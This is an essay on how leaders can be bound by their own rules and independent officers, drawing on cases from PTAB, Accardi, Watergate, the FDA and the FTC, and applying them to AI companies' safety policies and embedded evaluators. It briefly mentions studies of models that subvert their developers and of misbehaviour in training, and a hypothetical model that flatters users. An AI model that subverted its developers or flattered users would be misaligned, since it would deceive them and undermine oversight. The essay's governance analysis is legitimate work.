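John Squires took back the rest within about a month of becoming director. Under his memo, *Director Institution of AIA Trial Proceedings* (Squires, 2025), the director has, since 20 October 2025, consulted at least three judges and then decided whether to open each case. He may refer a complicated petition to members of the board. Panels of three judges still conduct the trials.

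The table gives the results from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026). The government's fiscal year begins in October.

| Fiscal year | Petitions granted a trial | Petitions refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 769 | 398 | 66% |
| 2023 | 752 | 375 | 67% |
| 2024 | 740 | 347 | 68% |
| 2025 | 616 | 619 | 50% |
| 2026, to June | 314 | 509 | 38% |

Much of the fall came before Squires's memo, so the March change must explain a good deal of it. JD Supra's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB* reports that in fiscal 2025 the director refused 304 petitions on discretionary grounds and referred 201 to the board, a refusal rate of 60 per cent. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026 the director refused 407 of 681, also 60 per cent, but the new process had affected only part of fiscal 2025. Petitions that got past this stage in fiscal 2026 still succeeded three times out of four.

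If the judges had opened those 407 cases at the rate of earlier years, roughly 270 would have gone to trial, although the mix of petitions may have changed. None of them would appear in a count of director reviews, because the judges never made a decision for the director to reverse. Challengers seem to have adjusted too, since the office received only 395 new petitions in those nine months, fewer than half the number it decided.

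The refusals may still have been right. Deciding which disputes deserve the office's time is a policy choice that the law assigns to the director. A later memo by Squires makes the policy fairly clear. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) reports that the director will also consider the extent to which the companies' products are made and sold in the United States. A political appointee is better placed than a patent judge to make and defend such a choice.

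Squires said that his change "returns accountability for such decisions to the Director", and it is now clear who is responsible for them. But he announces most of them in a summary notice, and according to Jones Day's *Discretionary Decision Statistics Update*, these notices give no reasoning and do not specify whether a refusal rests on discretion or on the merits. A company whose petition fails therefore cannot tell whether the director thought its evidence weak or refused it for policy reasons, and neither can anyone trying to judge how well he uses the power. The law also bars ordinary appeals from these decisions.

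## Rules that bind a leader until the leader changes them

The patent office's director is free to adopt a rule requiring him to give reasons for his refusals. He would then have to follow it until he repealed it, because US courts generally hold agency heads to their own regulations, even when no statute required those regulations. The principle is named after *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a deportation case decided by the U.S. Supreme Court.

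### The Attorney General's list

Joseph Accardi entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without inspection, and he accepted that the government could deport him. He asked the government to suspend his deportation, which the law allowed the Attorney General to do for some people of good character. The Attorney General had delegated these decisions by regulation to a Board of Immigration Appeals. He appointed the Board's members and could dismiss them at will, but the regulation required them to use their own judgement. He could also decide any case himself.

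In October 1952, while Accardi's case was pending, the Attorney General announced that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". Accardi alleged that a confidential list of a hundred such people, including him, had circulated in the immigration service and the Board. He also offered evidence that the head of the service had told Accardi's former lawyer that the list made the case hopeless. Six months after the announcement, the Board ruled against Accardi.

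Five of the nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a breach of the regulation. The majority wrote that while the regulation stood, the Attorney General "denies himself the right to sidestep the Board or dictate its decision". He could still amend the regulation, or openly reverse the Board after it had decided, but he could not make the decision himself and let the Board appear to have made it.

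In dissent, Robert Jackson made much the same argument as the sceptic about separate teams. The Board was the Attorney General's own staff, and he could revise everything it did, so Jackson did not see how a court could fault the Attorney General for influencing it too much. The majority answered that the Attorney General's final review would be meaningless unless the Board had first reached its own view.

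Accardi won only the chance to prove his claim. After a full hearing, the trial court found that the members had decided "free from any dictation or suggestion", and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1955. The finding may well have been correct, but a rule against dictation does little to stop members who serve at the Attorney General's pleasure from guessing what he wants, as these members could have done.

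### The Watergate special prosecutor

In May 1973 the Justice Department appointed Archibald Cox to investigate the Watergate break-in and allegations against President Nixon and his staff. The department had negotiated the terms of his post with a Senate committee and put them in a regulation, which allowed his removal only for "extraordinary improprieties". That October, Cox insisted that the White House obey a court order, and Nixon told the department to dismiss Cox. The Attorney General resigned rather than comply, and Nixon dismissed the Deputy Attorney General for refusing. Robert Bork, who became Acting Attorney General, dismissed Cox on 20 October. Three days later Bork repealed the regulation, and in November he issued a nearly identical one for a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski.

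In *Nader v. Bork*, the trial judge, Gesell (1973), declared Cox's dismissal illegal. The regulation had the force of law on 20 October, and Bork admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety. The later repeal of the regulation did not make the dismissal legal. An agency may revoke its rules but not arbitrarily, and Gesell thought this revocation was "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox while keeping his office. He also thought the regulation barred the department from abolishing the office without the prosecutor's consent, and saw no reason why an Attorney General could not bind his successors in this way.

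Cox did not get his job back. He had not joined the lawsuit and was returning to Harvard, and Gesell did not want to interrupt Jaworski's investigation. Gesell dismissed the campaigner Ralph Nader from the case because Nader had no legal right to sue. The case continued because three members of Congress had joined it, and Congress was considering new legislation and Nixon's impeachment. Gesell also held that the promises of independence the Senate had obtained before Cox's appointment had no legal effect.

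The new regulation lasted longer. Jaworski sought tapes of Nixon's conversations for a criminal trial, and Nixon's lawyer argued that courts had no authority to decide a dispute between a President and his subordinate. All eight participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). The Attorney General could in theory still revoke the regulation that let Jaworski contest the President's claims of privilege, but until he did, it bound the whole executive branch. The Court ordered Nixon to give the tapes to the trial judge, and Nixon resigned about two weeks later.

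Jaworski's regulation was slightly stronger than Cox's, because the President could not have him removed without the consensus of eight congressional leaders. But a new Attorney General could have tried to repeal it as quickly as Bork had repealed the old one. The biggest change was the political risk of firing the prosecutor. Cox's dismissal had led members of Congress to call for Nixon's impeachment, and a second dismissal would probably have hurt Nixon more.

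### Slow repeal and someone to enforce the rule

How well a leader's own rule restrains the leader depends on how slow and public its repeal must be, and on who can enforce it until then. If Bork had been required to announce the repeal a month in advance, the protests would have started while Cox was still in office. If nobody had been able to sue, no court would have ruled on the dismissal.

Suppose the company in the invented launch has a rule that no model may go on sale while it fails a test based on the specification. If the chief executive can repeal the rule by email on Thursday, the rule will hardly delay the launch. The company could instead require the board's approval and thirty days' public notice for any repeal, and apply the repeal only to models whose testing has not yet begun. A launch on Friday would then break the rule whatever the chief executive did on Thursday. These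 limits would also slow the company in correcting a bad test, so it would need an exception for real mistakes, preferably one that the chief executive cannot grant alone.

Enforcement is harder to arrange. Accardi could go to court because regulations authorised by statute have the force of law, which a company's policy ordinarily lacks. The directors can insist that the company follow its policy, but they can also agree to ignore it. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive if it misled customers about something that mattered to them. A company could bind itself more firmly by putting the rule in a contract with a large customer or investor, who could then sue over a breach and would have to consent to any change in the terms.

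### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The pledge did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic repeated it in the May 2025 version.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the company's commitment to delay a model depend on its competitors. The commitment covers highly capable models, meaning those that could greatly accelerate the work of top research teams, and applies in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence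 that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind.

Anthropic left out that case on purpose. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said in its announcement that its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had moved slowly, and one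 company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. He added that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The company's own log partly supports this. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude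 theft by sophisticated insiders. Both changes were small and the company disclosed them, but each made a requirement easier to meet around the time it became demanding.

The GovAI analysis was more mixed. It warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it favored an honest policy over a pledge that Anthropic would not keep.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone could make the world less safe. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, as it obviously would with a rival close behind. Anthropic changed the pledge before it had to act on it, so unlike Bork, it broke no rule. But nobody can know whether its leaders would have kept the pledge under pressure.

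The repeal was public, but Anthropic did not have to announce it in advance. The board has to approve a change to the policy, and the company may publish the new version as late as the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May. A policy that is easy to amend can also become stricter. Version 3.2, released in April, allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so critics can compare them.

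The latest version adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but this is a statement of intent that nobody could enforce. Anthropic mostly enforces the rest internally. The board receives a quarterly summary of the breaches that staff report. If the company confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board but may choose whether to tell the public.

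### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, lets an outside party, the state's Attorney General, enforce a developer's own rules. Its main duties have applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A developer that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The Act also penalises materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

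This is close to the *Accardi* principle, since the company writes the rule and the law holds the company to it. The company can still amend the rule, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. A chief executive could therefore have the framework rewritten on Thursday, launch on Friday and explain the change the following month. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public case would probably deter a leader more.

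New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows the Californian law, including the duty to comply with a published framework and the freedom to revise it. The state's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

A developer can decide which of its documents the laws will cover. Anthropic meets these requirements through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaching the policy does not automatically breach California's Act. The company could still break the Act by misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI likewise wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly with the Act in mind.

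Neither law requires a developer to publish a model specification or to train a model towards one. Both cover catastrophic risk, which California defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that flatters poor essays is far outside this definition. The laws would apply to part of a specification only if the developer included that part in its framework, for example by listing the model's refusal to help make biological weapons as a safeguard.

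### Overrides at the Food and Drug Administration

A rule can also leave the leader free to overrule staff but require a written record. Regulations at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, require the file on a decision to show significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Staff who worked on the matter may add their own views. For new drugs, a 2007 law passed by Congress also requires the FDA to publish the reviews behind an approval, including disagreements, and bars managers from altering a scientific review once it is final. A director who disagrees with the reviewers must write a separate memo.

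In 2016 the FDA had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The main trial had only 12 patients. The drug seemed to raise their levels of a missing muscle protein, but only by a fraction of one per cent of normal, and the agency's reviewers did not think such a small rise was reasonably likely to help. An outside advisory committee narrowly agreed with them. Janet Woodcock, who directed the agency's drug centre, decided to approve it anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior reviewer, appealed through the agency's process for scientific disputes, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug that September.

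The agency published the reviews, the appeal and Califf's decision. Readers could see the strongest case against the drug, made by the people who had studied it most closely, and could see who had rejected that case. They also learned that Woodcock had told colleagues that the manufacturer might not have enough money to continue studying eteplirsen and similar drugs without an approval. An announcement of the decision alone would not have revealed that concern. Within weeks a large insurer, Anthem, declined to cover the drug because it considered the benefit unproven.

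But the approval stood. The FDA had required a further trial to confirm that the drug worked, and seven years later the trial was still unfinished. Publicity did not prevent further overrides. In 2023 and 2024 another centre director, Peter Marks, overruled reviewers to approve a gene therapy from the same manufacturer and then to widen its use.

In May 2025 Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, overruled staff because he favored a more cautious approach. Reviewers had supported approving two Covid-19 vaccines, from Novavax and Moderna, for everyone aged 12 and over. Prasad limited them to people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. He explained in memos that Covid-19 had become less deadly and most people already had some immunity, so even rare side effects could outweigh the benefit for healthy younger people.

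The FDA posted the memos in early July, so outsiders could compare Prasad's reasoning with his staff's and dispute it. By then the approvals were in force. In late August the agency put similar limits on the main Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna.

In both years, publication showed who was responsible and gave critics the evidence they needed, but it came too late to affect the decision. A leader who knows that a bad report will become public may also have more reason to pressure its authors before they finish it, and the ban on altering a final review does not cover drafts. Civil servants at the FDA can resist such pressure more safely than a company's evaluators because they have some protection against dismissal.

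### A record of the Friday launch

If the company in the hypothetical launch had to publish its overrides, a useful record would include the chief executive's reasons and any changes to a team's standard, staff or resources, because a leader can also overrule a team through those changes.

| Entry | What it would contain in this case | What it would help to expose |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators' final report, unaltered | Wednesday's finding that the model praises far too many poor essays and unsound business plans | Pressure to rewrite or withdraw the report |
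| The specification and pass mark when testing began, with any later changes | The ban on flattery, and confirmation that nobody has changed it | A standard lowered to let this model pass |
| Objections to the tests, and the evaluators' replies | The head of training's argument that the tests are too harsh | Private lobbying of the chief executive |
| Resources and staff | The time and computing power the evaluators asked for and received, and any departures from the team | A test too small to give a clear result, or a convenient dismissal |
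| The decision | The chief executive's name, the time, and whether she rejects the finding or accepts it and launches anyway | A failed test presented as a pass |
| Reasons and next steps | The cost of missing Friday, a date for the repair, and what the company will tell users meanwhile | A promise of repair that the company later forgets |

The chief executive would probably find the entry on the decision the hardest to write. If she rejects the finding that the model flatters its users, she has to explain what is wrong with the tests, and other researchers can check her explanation. If she accepts it, she has to admit that the company is selling the model anyway and state her reason, which may be a good one, such as a worse fault in the model already on sale.

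The directors should receive the record on Thursday, while they can still stop the launch, and the public should receive it on Friday, when the model is released. The company could remove test questions from the record if the training team might otherwise use them, as long as it marked each removal. It would also need to publish a record for every launch, even when the evaluators raised no objection. Otherwise a chief executive could launch on Tuesday, before the evaluators had reported, and publish nothing because there was no objection to override.

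## Officers and auditors the leader cannot easily dismiss

A record of a launch is reliable only if the evaluators are willing to report bad results. A head of evaluation whom the chief executive can dismiss may soften an unfavorable report without being asked to. The usual remedy is removal protection, which limits who may dismiss an officer and on what grounds. But even an officer whom nobody can dismiss may have no staff, no access to the files and nobody to report findings to.

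### Six parts of independence

An independent officer works inside an organisation but is at least partly outside its leader's control. The officer's independence depends on who appoints them, who can remove them and on what grounds, who sets their budget, what they may see, to whom they may report or publish, and whether they can block a decision or only advise on it. An outsider can check each of these in a statute, contract or company policy.

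A weakness in one part of an officer's position can cancel a strength in another. An officer who sees everything but reports only to the chief executive gives no one else any information. An officer who can publish freely but sees only what the company provides may miss problems and truthfully report that nothing looked wrong. A leader who cannot dismiss an officer can still cut the officer's budget, or wait for the term to end and appoint someone less likely to speak up.

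Five existing offices differ widely on these points. Inspectors general audit and investigate US federal agencies from inside. A Federal Reserve regulation, 12 CFR 252.33, requires large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer. Article 38 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects data protection officers, who advise organisations on their handling of personal data. The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides which employers and unions to prosecute before the Board. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission hears employers' challenges to workplace-safety citations from the Secretary of Labor.

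In the table, a high score means the leader in the first row has little control over that part. The scores for inspectors general apply to the large agencies.

| | Inspector general | Bank chief risk officer | Data protection officer | NLRB general counsel | Safety review commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader to be checked | Agency head | Chief executive | Company's management | Members of the Board | Secretary of Labor |
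| Appointment | High: President, with the Senate's consent | Low: the bank | Low: the company | High: President, with the Senate's consent | High: President, with the Senate's consent |
| Removal | High: only the President, after notice to Congress | Low: the regulation sets no limit | Partial: not for doing the job | High: only the President, at will | High: only the President, and by statute only for cause |
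| Budget | Partial: a separate line in the President's budget | Partial: pay must be consistent with objective assessment | Partial: the company must provide the necessary resources | Low: shares the Board's funding | High: its own funding from Congress |
| Access | High: nearly all agency records | Partial: a duty to monitor risk across the firm | High: personal data and how the company uses it | High: runs the investigations | Partial: the hearing record |
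| Reporting | High: Congress, through the agency head, who may add comments | High: the board's risk committee as well as the chief executive | Partial: top management, with a line to the regulator | High: argues cases openly | High: publishes its decisions |
| Power to block | Low: recommends | Partial: oversees risk limits but has no express veto | Low: advises | High: can refuse to bring a case | High: can cancel a citation |

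Congress gave the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel final authority over prosecutions in 1947, after complaints that the Board was both prosecutor and judge. The Board cannot order the counsel to bring a case, but the President can dismiss the counsel at will. Joe Biden dismissed Peter Robb on his first day in office in 2021, about ten months before Robb's term expired, and Donald Trump dismissed Robb's successor a week after returning to office in 2025. A company could similarly protect its head of evaluation from the chief executive but still let the directors dismiss her.

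The safety commission has the highest scores, but it doesn't control the standard it applies. In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Secretary of Labor had cited a steel company because 28 workers' respirators had failed a fit test, which exposed some of them to too much coke-oven smoke. The commission read the regulation more narrowly and cancelled the citation. The Supreme Court held unanimously that when a safety regulation is ambiguous, courts should follow the Secretary's reasonable reading, because Congress had made the Secretary responsible for policy and the commission for neutral judging. An AI company that copied this division would have the specification team decide what "flatter" means and the evaluators determine whether the model had done it. A chief executive who controlled the specification team could still win some disputes with the evaluators by reinterpreting the word.

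A President can also weaken the commission without dismissing anyone. It lost its quorum in April 2023 as members' terms ended, and two years later it had no members.

### Inspectors general and commissioners

Under federal law, a President can dismiss an inspector general for any reason but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, a detailed explanation. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general with immediate effect, in short emails that cited changing priorities. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the dismissals were illegal. She refused to reinstate the inspectors because Trump could give notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

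A court had likewise ruled Archibald Cox's dismissal illegal, but he did not return to the job. The notice period gives Congress time to object while the inspector is still at work. It protects very little if a President skips it and the courts will not reinstate the officer.

FTC commissioners had stronger protection from dismissal. They served seven-year terms, and the President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), on the theory that the FTC's work was mainly legislative and judicial. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the permitted grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

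In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices overruled that decision and struck down FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who cannot do all the work himself and so must be able to dismiss the people who do it for him. They also argued that this lets voters know whom to blame. The majority counted the FTC's rule-making, lawsuits and in-house adjudication as executive power.

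The last of these matters most for separation of functions because the commissioners still judge complaints they issued themselves, and they now know the President can dismiss them if he dislikes the result. The 1937 committee worried about this kind of pressure on officials who both make policy and judge cases.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions, including the NLRB, probably now serve at the President's pleasure. The Court did not decide the status of bodies such as the Tax Court, or of inferior officers, who work under a superior whom the President appoints. The safety commission's position is uncertain because it only decides cases. Civil service tenure and the 1946 Act's protection for hearing officers may also be in doubt. But the Court has never questioned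 general procedural rules, so the staff separation in section 554(d), which bars a prosecutor from supervising an administrative law judge, looks safe even if the judge becomes easier to dismiss.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its distinct history. On the same day, it decided *Trump v. Cook*, which concerned the President's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, for cause. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Ballotpedia reports that five justices left in place an order keeping her in office during the lawsuit. They thought that without the order, her protection would become "little more than at-will employment".

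Unlike the inspectors general, Cook kept working while the courts considered her case. For an officer in the middle of an investigation, being able to keep working may matter more than the list of permitted reasons for removal. A company that wanted to protect its head of evaluation could promise that she would keep her job and her access until someone other than the chief executive decided whether there was good cause to remove her.

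Before the *Slaughter* decision, Campbell's *Separation of Powers* proposed that Congress move each independent agency's executive functions to a new body under the President and leave rule-making and judging with officials he could not dismiss at will. The proposal, which resembles the 1937 committee's plan, now looks difficult because the Court classed the FTC's rule-making and judging as executive too. Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes members of the minority party, before a commission acts.

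None of this limits what a legislature may require of companies. *Slaughter* protects the President's power over people who carry out federal law, and a chief executive has no similar constitutional right to dismiss a head of evaluation. But the Court's argument about blame applies to companies too. If nobody can dismiss an officer who makes bad decisions, it is unclear who is accountable for those decisions.

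### Two safety officers at AI companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads OpenAI's work on severe risks, are hard to score on the same six parts because the companies' published frameworks leave so much out. "Unpublished" in the table means that the framework has no rule on the point, although the company may have a private one.

| Part | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI: head of preparedness |
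|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Removal | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Budget | Unpublished for the office, though the officer checks the resources for the whole policy | Unpublished |
| Access | High: Risk Reports, staff criticisms and most reports of breaches | Unpublished for the post; the Safety Advisory Group sees reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Reporting | Partial: the board and the Trust, jointly with the chief executive | Unpublished for the post; the group reports to the leadership |
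| Power to block | High on paper: approves jointly with the chief executive | Low: the group recommends and the leadership decides |

Anthropic's officer has an apparent veto but no published protection against being replaced for using it. OpenAI's head of preparedness has a weaker position, and the job's history doesn't suggest much security. OpenAI moved the first person in the role, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024, about nine months after announcing his appointment. The company may have had a good reason, but no rule required it to give one.

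European law lets data protection officers hold a second job only if it creates no conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a second job creates a conflict if it involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data. An equivalent rule for AI, like the standard from Calvin Collier's case, would probably rule out Anthropic's chief science officer.

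### Internal audit and the three lines

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposes that AI companies borrow a structure from banks and other large firms that divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The first line is the people who create the risk, such as researchers and product teams, along with their managers. They must manage it as part of their ordinary work. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or ethics, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

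In the invented launch, the head of training is in the first line. The evaluation team seems to belong in the second, since it tests the work and argues with the people who did it. An internal auditor would review the evaluation without grading the essays again. She would ask whether the evaluators had enough time, whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the result, and whether Wednesday's report reached the directors unaltered.

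Schuett developed the third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Internal auditors are organisationally independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. He argues that they could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. They can report on the chief executive's work without his or her approval, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports need the chief executive's approval.

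Schuett is fairly modest about the benefits of internal audit. It slows a company down, senior managers can capture it, and it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. This is difficult in AI, where few people know what good practice is. Even in banking, which had the three-line structure before the 2008 financial crisis, there is little evidence that the structure reduces harm.

Of the six parts, an internal auditor would score well on reporting and, if the board protects the position, on removal. But the auditor cannot block a launch and depends on the company for a salary.

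### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators at least have a different employer. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with about the same access as employees, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI.

The consulting firm Accenture was a strange first choice of embedded evaluator for Anthropic. Anthropic would pay it directly and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own requirements also seem to rule out the arrangement. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that these include holding no shares in the company and not depending on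 it financially or operationally.

US law has dealt with the same conflict in financial auditing since 2002. A listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, hires and pays the auditor, and the auditor may not sell the company certain kinds of consulting.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement, in which six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what it covers.

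Other evaluators have less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow topic and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, began there, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. In the middle tier, an evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

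Bad publicity may have influenced these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. The consultant said six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A more basic difference is that the state sends in bank examiners and gives them legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

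OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised "deep access" to models, code, training data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It can publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.
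- METR will first study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the broad survey it had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

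None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. An evaluator with that job could ask whether the leadership had overruled the Safety Advisory Group, and why. The four may learn a lot about the models without finding this out.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing. But often the only evidence of an override is what people remember of a meeting, and this rule makes such evidence the hardest to publish.

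Employees also have to be willing to talk to outside assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account and says it is committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but staff who believe Balesni will be careful about what they tell an assessor.

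### What the White House accord asks for

OpenAI presented its agreements partly as a way of meeting the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and an independent board committee that receives the reports. This structure is close to Schuett's three lines, with an outside auditor added.

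The outside auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as intended. If those controls include no test for flattery, the auditor could confirm that they all work and never mention that the model flatters its users. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing, though the companies will meet to agree on standards.

The accord scores poorly on the six parts. The company picks the auditor, the auditor cannot block anything, and the auditing clause has no rule about dismissal, payment, access or publication. The clause does require the auditor's reports to reach the board committee, so the chief executive should not be the only reader.

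The signatories conceded that it might make sense to turn these steps into law, and Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside auditing. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a promise, but a compulsory auditor can be as timid as a voluntary one if the company chooses the firm, pays it and decides whether to rehire it.

### Capture and access

Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may go easy on it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of its pilot with several AI companies, including an option for companies to leave silently. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it held back an unflattering claim.

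METR wanted to be invited back, and that put pressure on it without anyone having to make a threat. Under similar pressure, the evaluators in the invented launch might describe a doubtful answer as "warm". METR's funding makes it less vulnerable than most, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still needs access, which only the companies can give.

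There is also evidence against capture. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey it cited was weak evidence. Anthropic gave METR much greater access that autumn. One case doesn't prove much, and the finding did not stop a launch, but it shows that an evaluator can publish criticism of a company and keep the relationship.

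More access would not solve every problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, who thinks it very hard to show that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. With science this uncertain, a company can nearly always find a respectable reason to dispute a finding it dislikes. An auditor's findings about conduct are harder to dispute, such as whether the evaluators got the 5,000 test answers they asked for.

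### An officer who can stop a launch

A leader can easily ignore an officer who only gives advice. Giving the officer a veto would address this, but an officer who can stop work without being accountable for any results will probably stop too much of it.

Suppose a launch carries a 2 per cent chance of harm that would cost $100 million, and a delay would certainly cost $10 million. The expected harm is $2 million, so on these figures the company should launch. But if the officer approves the launch and the harm occurs, she loses her job and her reputation, while others bear the cost of a delay. She therefore has a strong incentive to block a launch that is worth the risk. She would have the same incentive if the figures were different and blocking were right, so the directors can learn little from her veto about whether the launch is worth the risk.

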